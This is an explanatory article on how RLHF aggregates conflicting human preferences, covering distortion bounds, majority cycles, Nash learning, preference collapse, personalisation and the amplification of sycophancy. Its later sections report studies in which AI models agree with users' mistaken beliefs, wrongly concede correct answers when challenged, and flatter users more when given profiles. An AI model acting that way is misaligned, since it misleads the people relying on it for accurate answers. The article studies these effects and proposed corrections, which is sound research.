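If every annotator prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model always scores the preferred answer higher. This isn't guaranteed for real reward models, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that a large family of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

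A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 90% of people always prefer the longer of two answers, 10% always prefer the shorter, and everyone prefers the warmer answer if the lengths are equal. Annotators compare every pair of these four answers equally often:

| Answer | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 words | 1.0 |
| Q | 100 words | 0.9 |
| R | 200 words | 0 |
| S | 400 words | 1.0 |

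Everyone prefers P to Q, but Q scores about 0.06 higher because the best-fitting weights are about +1.0 per 100 words and −0.6 per unit of warmth.

The cause is how the model handles length. People prefer the longer answer 90% of the time whether it has 100 or 300 extra words, but a weighted sum has to make the score gap for 300 extra words three times as large as the gap for 100. The model therefore underrates R, which is only a little longer than P and Q. Since R is the only cold answer, a negative weight on warmth raises its score and improves the overall fit. The comparison between P and Q has little influence because they are so similar.

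This case is simplified. Annotators rarely agree completely, and most reward models are neural networks that can adjust their features during training, although Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of model. But every standard voting rule passes this test, and the failure shows that the Borda theorem only approximately describes a model that has to generalise.

### How much benefit training can lose

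Gölz and colleagues measured how far an alignment method can fall short using its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit to users and the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method delivers only half the achievable average benefit. They assumed that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values. They also assumed that the developer can collect any number of comparisons, but only one from each person.

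Even then, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

This bound is about 2.53 at η = 5. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues constructed a population in which 4.8% of people, for instance, could value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. The few people who care a lot balance the many who hardly care, so in every pair, each answer is chosen 50% of the time. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but no method can identify it from these comparisons. This population is very unusual, since nearly everyone in it gets almost no value from any answer.

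RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the model can move from the base model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at η = 5. It is always higher than the unavoidable minimum, and at least about twice as high for large η. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

With a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. The following example, based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, uses η = 5:

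| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 2.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.195 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

Suppose annotators nearly always compare A or B with C and rarely compare A with B. Both usually lose to C, but B wins 2.94% of the time and A wins 2.91%, because the minority strongly prefers B. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A. This matters if the base model almost never writes C and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. Training can then only shift probability between A and B, and it shifts it toward B, which is worth about an eighth as much as A. At η = 10, the same construction can reduce value by a factor of more than 600. If the developer can choose the compared pairs freely, the distortion has no upper limit.

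### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Sometimes no ranking of the answers can match what the majority prefers. Xiao and colleagues give the classic example, in which three equal groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, and training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model.

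*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines how often such cycles arise. According to Xiao and colleagues, who cite its results, even three annotators become almost certain to produce a cycle as the number of answers grows. But such a calculation depends on how varied people's rankings are, and a cycle among mediocre answers may do no harm if another answer beats them all.

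Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, avoids scores altogether. The developer trains a preference model that reads two answers and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself. Each player writes an answer, and the player whose answer people would prefer wins. Training aims for the point at which no rival could win more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, it looks for the model π that achieves

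max over π of the min over π′ of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s answer).

Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for giving each answer. In the cycle with three equal groups, it gives each answer a third of the time. An uneven cycle is more revealing. Mishra's paper contains one with these shares:

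| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | X, Y, Z |
| 45% | Y, Z, X |
| 25% | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y with 55% of the vote, Y beats Z with 75%, and Z beats X with 70%. Y wins 60% of its comparisons overall, so an unrestricted reward model ranks Y first. The maximal lottery gives X 50% of the time, Y 40% and Z 10%. This mixture wins exactly half the time against any rival that always gives the same answer.

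Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion, about 2.53 at η = 5, with or without a limit on drift. Their proof uses the fact that, under the Bradley–Terry curve, if one model wins at least half of its comparisons with another, the other's average benefit can be at most 2.53 times as high. A model trained by Nash learning wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted rival, including whichever one would benefit people most. The Borda winner might lose to that rival, so the proof for RLHF has to compare both with the average candidate, which uses the factor of 2.53 twice and gives 6.4.

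A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the uneven cycle, suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0. Always answering Y gives an average benefit of 0.60, while the maximal lottery gives 0.50 because half of its answers are X, which has the lowest average value of the three. The guarantee also covers only the average across the whole population, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to particular groups of users. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change a maximal lottery, although exact copies can't.

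*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that Nash learning at least makes the voting rule explicit, but the survey doesn't yet treat all such links between alignment and social choice as settled practice.

### How far the worst cases apply

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper, replies most directly to the results on RLHF. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the base model writes, not from RLHF itself. In the example above, annotators saw C constantly but the base model almost never wrote it. Without such a mismatch, the distortion of RLHF with a cap on extreme scores grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate. Otherwise, the distortion also grows with the logarithm of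 the mismatch, which is moderate unless some answers are vastly more common in one source than in the other.

How reassuring this is depends on where the comparisons come from. If annotators compare the base model's own answers, there should be little mismatch. Developers who reuse a public dataset or another team's reward model, as Rufus-Air's developers did, have less reason to assume the mismatch is small.

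A second reply is that people often agree. Halpern and colleagues accept that standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators mostly want the same thing. If everyone has the same values, a Bradley–Terry reward model with enough data recovers them, and nothing is lost to conflicting preferences. Gölz and colleagues regard their lower bound as quite reasonable for a worst case. If people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and the minimum distortion is 2.34.

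Researchers can also recover much of the missing information by asking each person a second question. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value, but not how unequally people benefit from it. Two comparisons per person reveal the entire distribution of preferences, as does one comparison if people also say whether their preference is strong.

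The result about averages seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues' proof that one comparison per person is not enough, but the two rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength and that the researcher can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen way. The first assumption rules out a population in which some people care more than others about everything.

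In the example with the mild majority, a retest at η = 20 would show that people hold firm and opposing views, because they would repeat their choice about 87% of the time, compared with about 50% if everyone were close to indifferent. But it wouldn't show that the minority had ten times as much at stake, because at η = 20 someone who values B only 0.3 more than A would also pick B nearly every time.

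A second comparison from the same person is useful only if the developer records who made it. Ge and colleagues observe that preference datasets typically don't keep annotators' identities. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the worst-case guarantee for RLHF or Nash learning, neither of which uses the fact that two choices came from the same person.

Nobody can calculate the loss of benefit directly from ordinary preference data, because the calculation requires values that comparisons don't reveal. Aouad and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They used "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users, whose values the researchers could look up. The reward from standard RLHF disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of comparisons. Their alternative, the sign estimator, reduced this to 8%. It learns only which of two answers people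 choose more often, not by how much. It recovers the average preference when people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, but it would still choose A over B in the example at η = 20, where the values are lopsided.

An error rate of 12% is much better than the worst cases, but it measures how often the ranking is wrong, not how much people lose as a result. The rate also depends on how well the simulated people represent real ones.

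The same questions apply to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues therefore warn that the top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that benefits users most on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, which matters because Borda scores depend on which opponents each chatbot meets.

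## How minority preferences are lost, and whether personalisation restores them

Even if a reward model records a minority's preferences perfectly, training a language model on its scores can remove those preferences from the language model's answers. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". Representative annotators wouldn't prevent it, because it arises after their preferences have been recorded. Developers could instead adapt the model to each user, but tests show that models given information about a user tend to endorse that user's mistakes more often.

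### How 60% support becomes 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reward model has learned this split exactly. The odds in favour of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Written in odds, the standard reweighting formula becomes

odds of A after training = odds of A in the base model × 1.5^β.

If the base model gives both answers equally often, this is the earlier example of a 0.405 gap between scores, and A's share rises from 60% at β = 1 to 98% at β = 10. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer for this split and two others:

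| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 55% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The bottom two rows are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers typically choose penalties equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. The penalty behind the formula was still the most popular way to restrain RLHF in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

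These figures describe the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping training before that point reduces the effect, but argue that it can't remove the effect, because training still moves towards a biased target.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If the 40% hold a considered view, the model has almost eliminated it. But if they clicked the wrong button, a model that reproduced their choices would give a bad answer 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic-HH, where raters disagree on 37% of comparisons and much of the disagreement may be random. In that case, exaggerating the majority's preference removes noise from the data, as a majority vote would.

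### What the base model contributes

The base model's tendencies can outweigh people's preferences. When 60% of people prefer A and β = 1, a base model that gives A 80% of the time ends up giving it 86% of the time, and one that gives A 20% of the time ends up at 27%. If the base model gives A only 1% of the time, β has to exceed 11 before A becomes the more common answer. The base model can therefore suppress a majority's view as well as a minority's. Xiao and colleagues use "collapse" in its strict sense only for the limiting case where the base model never gives one of the answers. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with other measures of drift from the same family doesn't remove the base model's influence.

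One test of how lopsided base models are used pairs of answers to the same prompt, drawn from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base model often gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

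But if length is the explanation, the experiment is weak evidence about minority opinions. A model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, each very improbable, and two answers that express the same opinion can differ a thousandfold in probability. To measure lost opinions, researchers would have to draw many answers and count the opinions in them.

### Matching answers to people's preferences

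Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty for drifting from the base model with a bonus for variety. The developer maximises the average of

r(answer) − log(probability of the answer).

Moving a little probability from B to A raises the reward by r(A) − r(B) and the penalty by log P(A) − log P(B), per unit moved. These are equal at the optimum, so the odds of A are exp(r(A) − r(B)), or 1.5, regardless of the base model's probabilities, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time.

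Without the base model, however, nothing keeps the answers readable, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and the reward model has never learned to score them. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is word by word, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B with this method, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to text that is reasonably probable under the base model and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

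The paper scores this compromise by how far the language model's relative probabilities for two answers are from the reward model's preference, with zero as a perfect match. At best, the score fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. Across all the penalty settings tested, the best version of the method reduced the score by 13% to 41%. In the Llama run with the 29% reduction, the answers were more than twice as long as after standard training. They were also less varied by the paper's own measure, even though the method is supposed to reward variety.

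The experiments didn't test the 60/40 problem at high β, because in the runs with stronger optimisation Xiao and colleagues multiplied the reward by β before calculating the target. At β = 10, a 60/40 split becomes a target of 98/2, so a model that matches the target perfectly still cuts the minority's share from 40% to 2%.

Slocum and colleagues address this more directly by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One controls variety and the other controls closeness to the base model, so the developer can adjust one without changing the other. When they asked an ordinary DPO model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name and the same family relationship. Their version varied both, and it garbled the text less than the usual method of making every word choice more random. It worked best at a setting between standard training and full proportionality,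 because quality fell when they pushed variety further.

Proportional answers also don't give more people what they want than the majority answer does. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. If a model always answers A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it answers A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Proportionality makes sense for someone who wants to know the range of opinion, or who draws many answers to a hard problem and needs them to differ. To serve both the majority and the minority well, a developer has to find an answer that both accept or find out which group each user belongs to.

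### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) look for a single model that both groups can accept. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. A single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. For any group with distinctive preferences, a language model trained on that reward model must do worse than one trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive or makes up less of the data.

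When two groups want different answers, any single model, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, must disappoint one of them. "Impossibility" is a strong word for that result, and the theorem is more useful for explaining which group bears the loss.

The method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts his or her choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
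3. While training the language model, keep checking which group's average reward is lowest, and adjust the model to raise it.

In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case, because the first group didn't care about length and the second didn't care about tone.

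The harder test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness or style. GPT-4 acted as all the annotators. When both groups in the first pair were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

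| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, second group outnumbered ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues stress the gap between the first row and the last. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. There the advantage is eight points for one pair and two or three for the others, and with only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

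Step 3 also requires the developer to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which preference data don't supply. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't affect how well it fits the data. But it could make the other group look worst served, which would change the training.

### What later experiments changed

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's data, which is a weakness if the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the data before it came close to parity. The paper's alternative uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how that group differs.

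In a version of the task where both groups liked short reviews, the new method scored 0.69 out of 1 for a minority that supplied 1% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.59, and a model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81. On school mathematics problems, the new method did much better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but worse at 15% and 20%. Sharing data seems to help most where MaxMin-RLHF has too little data to learn from.

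*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with 60 simulated raters. A single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and those of the other two about 40% of the time. Separate reward models reduced the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. These results add little, because the single model was right in only 47% of all cases and so had failed to learn what the raters wanted overall. The paper also describes one group as the majority, although each group had 20 raters.

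### The argument for learning personal preferences

In a position paper published in June, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop looking for one model that suits everyone. She claims that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, and cites Arrow's theorem in support, though she accepts that its formal conditions don't carry over to RLHF. In her view, a developer who combines preferences is designing for an "average user" who may not exist. She calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size.

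The problem gets worse when people differ in several ways at once. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers, 60% prefer short ones and 60% prefer informal ones. If these preferences are unrelated, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three.

Gârbacea describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and none lose. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strong minority, the average benefit would be 0.76 if each person got the answer they preferred, compared with 0.70 if everyone got B and 0.36 if everyone got A. The developer wouldn't need to know how strongly people felt, which ordinary comparisons don't measure, because nobody's preference would have to outweigh anyone else's.

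She also answers several objections:

- Current models already satisfy most users. She replies that averages hide the people whom these models serve badly, and that satisfied users have nothing better to compare them with.
- People's preferences are unstable. She replies that some, such as a preferred style of communication, are fairly stable, and that a good system would treat these differently from preferences that change with the situation.
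- A model that knows its users can manipulate them. She takes this seriously, but argues that a single model also influences people, by making them more alike. In one study she cites, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

### Data, side effects and privacy

Learning a person's preferences takes data from that person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. The most promising method for new users was first trained on data from existing users to adapt to new ones. It needed between 30 and 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to a reward model trained on that person's full data. Even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with an email. The users in this test were simulated and perfectly consistent, so real people would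 probably have to supply more.

Personalisation did help the minority in that dataset. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model for each user succeeded. The method with the best average accuracy, which combined shared and individual learning, succeeded only in part, so a developer who looked only at averages would have chosen a worse method for this user.

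The gains from personalisation depended on how much people disagreed. The one dataset with human annotators contained summaries of Reddit posts, rated by five people who each sided with the majority at least 81% of the time. On this dataset, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, with or without personalisation.

Dong and colleagues also found what they call a personalisation tax. They took a reward model that could already judge safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. On the two simulated datasets, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. This counts against the claim that nobody loses, at least when personal training can overwrite everything the model has learned. The reward models were small and are now old, so the size of the loss may differ in current systems.

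Gârbacea counts privacy among the serious risks, because a system can infer someone's politics, health or finances from apparently harmless preferences. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, then had two models guess each student's political views from the conversations. Of the participants, 71% rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding of their views at least somewhat accurate, and 45% rated Claude Sonnet 4's that way.

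Stored information can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of facts about a user, followed by a question on an unrelated subject. For the median model, irrelevant facts affected the answer in 53% of cases. The team had searched for combinations of facts and questions that would cause this, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

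### Whether personalised models agree more with their users

Several studies have measured whether a personalised model reinforces what its user already believes, which is the most common worry about personalisation. Nearly all of them personalise the model by giving it a user profile or past conversations, as many chatbots do to remember their users. They don't train it on the user's choices, so their results are only indirect evidence about personal reward models.

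Jain and colleagues showed five models descriptions of personal conflicts and checked whether the models' advice ever suggested that the narrator had done something wrong. Adding a profile drawn from a participant's real conversations made most of the models more likely to side with the narrator. The reported increases were 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after a synthetic conversation that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect may come from long conversations in general.

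In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models under different conditions. Because a model can be right to agree, they counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

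The comparison conditions make this result more convincing. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and coding reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. When that conversation came between the user's own profile and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.4 points. So the effect came mainly from information that fitted the user, and it was strongest when that information was recent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the messages to elicit agreement, so they don't present the 7 points as an estimate for everyday use.

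In PersistBench, the median model deferred to a stored belief in 97% of cases where the belief was relevant to a neutral question. But Pulipaka and colleagues had again searched for examples that made models fail, so the result shows that such failures are easy to provoke in almost any model. The Meta study gives a better idea of how much a profile adds.

Personalisation increases some kinds of agreement but not others. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of the nine models tested offered more emotional support when they had information about the user. They didn't consistently change whom they blamed in a conflict, and when users asked for personal advice, they became less likely to accept the user's description of the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) separates harmful uses of memory from legitimate ones.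 For example, a model that remembers a user's allergy when suggesting a recipe is using memory legitimately, not to flatter the user.

### Questions that need one rule for everyone

Personalisation can't resolve disagreements about answers that affect other people. If one user wants help spreading a false rumour about a colleague and another finds this unacceptable, giving each of them a model that fits their preferences would still help the first user harm the colleague.

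Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", under which a developer may freely adapt style, tone, length and technical level, since these mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone. She would allow a model to adapt on value-laden and sensitive subjects only if users can see and correct what it has learned about them, and if safeguards stop it from reinforcing harmful patterns.

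The proposal is clearest for low-stakes preferences. Few people would object to a model that learns who likes short answers. Minority views on religion, politics or morality fall into the middle category, where the same adaptation can respect a person's convictions or shield them from every challenge. Gârbacea suggests that models should still expose users to other viewpoints, and notes that many people don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble. She doesn't say how much challenge is enough, or who should decide.

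Someone also has to set the limits. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation with a right to contest the outcome, as in a legal system. People will disagree about where the limits belong, and since the limits apply to everyone, their preferences will still have to be combined.

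## How training amplifies agreement with users' mistaken beliefs

A language model can endorse a user's mistaken beliefs without having a profile of the user, because a message often shows what its writer believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behavior, known as sycophancy, in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

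The companies had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause there. Shapira and colleagues later proved the conditions under which training on people's choices makes a model agree with false beliefs more or less often. Their account of the mechanism is convincing, but newer measurements suggest that much of the sycophancy in open models is already present before preference training starts.

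### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

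All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. The analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so some of the preference for answers that matched the user's beliefs may have come from cases where the user was right.

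A second test covered only users who were wrong. For 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

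Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. For example, the assistants sometimes repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became rarer with best-of-N sampling, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. A preference for agreement in the data was therefore not enough to predict the effect of training.

### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

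In one prompt from the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it can. Some of the base model's answers will agree with the user, and others will correct the mistake. What matters for the reward model is how annotators choose when they see one answer of each kind. For each such mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

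log(P(annotators prefer the agreeing answer) / P(annotators prefer the correcting answer)).

They then average this over all mixed pairs, weighting each answer by how likely the base model is to write it. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this average equals the reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If the agreeing answer wins 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is about 1.

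Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections without scoring higher on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher on average, because the second group loses so heavily.

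Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the annotators' bias is positive but the fitted gap is negative. They also prove that this can't happen if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For instance, if all true and fitted win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by three percentage points on average, a bias above 0.33 (agreeing answers winning about 58% of the time) guarantees a positive gap.

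### From a reward gap to more agreement

Training reweights the base model's answers by exp(β × reward), where β is the optimisation strength. Shapira and colleagues show that the resulting change in how often the model agrees is

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

Agreement is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward). Both the covariance and the average are taken over the base model's answers. Training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores, which makes the covariance positive, and less common when they are under-represented.

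If every agreeing answer scores exactly 1 higher than every correcting answer, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β). A base model that agrees 30% of the time has odds of 0.43. At β = 1, training raises the odds to 1.17, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time.

| Base model agrees | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 99.99% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 99.8% |

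At low β, the more confident base model is less affected because it rarely writes an agreeing answer that training could reinforce. In the formula, the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the base model's rate of agreement. This product is 0.21 when p is 30% and 0.02 when p is 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, which is true as p approaches zero, but the last column shows that a 2% rate gives little protection under strong optimisation. With a gap of 1, the model that started at 2% would agree more than half the time once β passed 3.9, and Slocum and colleagues put the typical β at 10 or more.

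The average gap predicts whether agreement rises or falls only when β is small. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers matter more. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while one correction in 20 is excellent and scores 3 and the other corrections score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1. By β = 2 it has fallen to 13%, because training has made the excellent corrections much more likely.

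This can also make sycophancy worse. In the example with the fawning answers, the average gap was −0.09, but most agreeing answers scored 0.41 higher than the corrections. Agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1, and at β = 10, training would raise it from 30% to 96%. The exception for mild majorities is therefore mathematically correct but offers little reassurance about a model trained at ordinary strength.

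### What public reward models favour

To find out how common a positive gap is, Shapira and colleagues used questions on trivia, mathematics and common misconceptions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. The user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

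The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

The instructions may also have made the supportive answers sound warmer or more certain, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for tone or length. Some of the prompts don't contain a mistake. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and the appendix lists a template in which the user suggests the correct answer. If these prompts counted towards the total, some of the agreement was harmless. The share also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, which determines how much training would change the model.

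Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-N to a different language model that had not yet had preference training. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

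The best-of-N result partly follows from the test's design, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on answers written for that purpose carries over to another model's ordinary answers, which was not guaranteed. The PPO comparison is weaker evidence for the theory because it involves only one pair of existing models, and the trained one may not have learned from any of the three reward models in the experiment.

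### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They ask which model stays closest to the ordinary trained one, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with a false belief no more often than the base model did. The developer can obtain it by training on

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement,

and applying the penalty only when the user is wrong. The right value of λ is

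λ = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers),

or zero if that is negative. When every agreeing answer scores 1 higher, λ is 1 at any β, and a base model that agreed 30% of the time still agrees 30% of the time after training. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be too expensive, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts. That version keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate could still go up on some prompts and down on others.

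The difficult part is building a detector that recognises agreement even when the model expresses it indirectly, for example by mentioning only the evidence on the user's side. If the detector makes regular mistakes, the model will learn to exploit them. Since the penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, the developer also needs a way to tell when the user is wrong. This is feasible for trivia questions with known answers, but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

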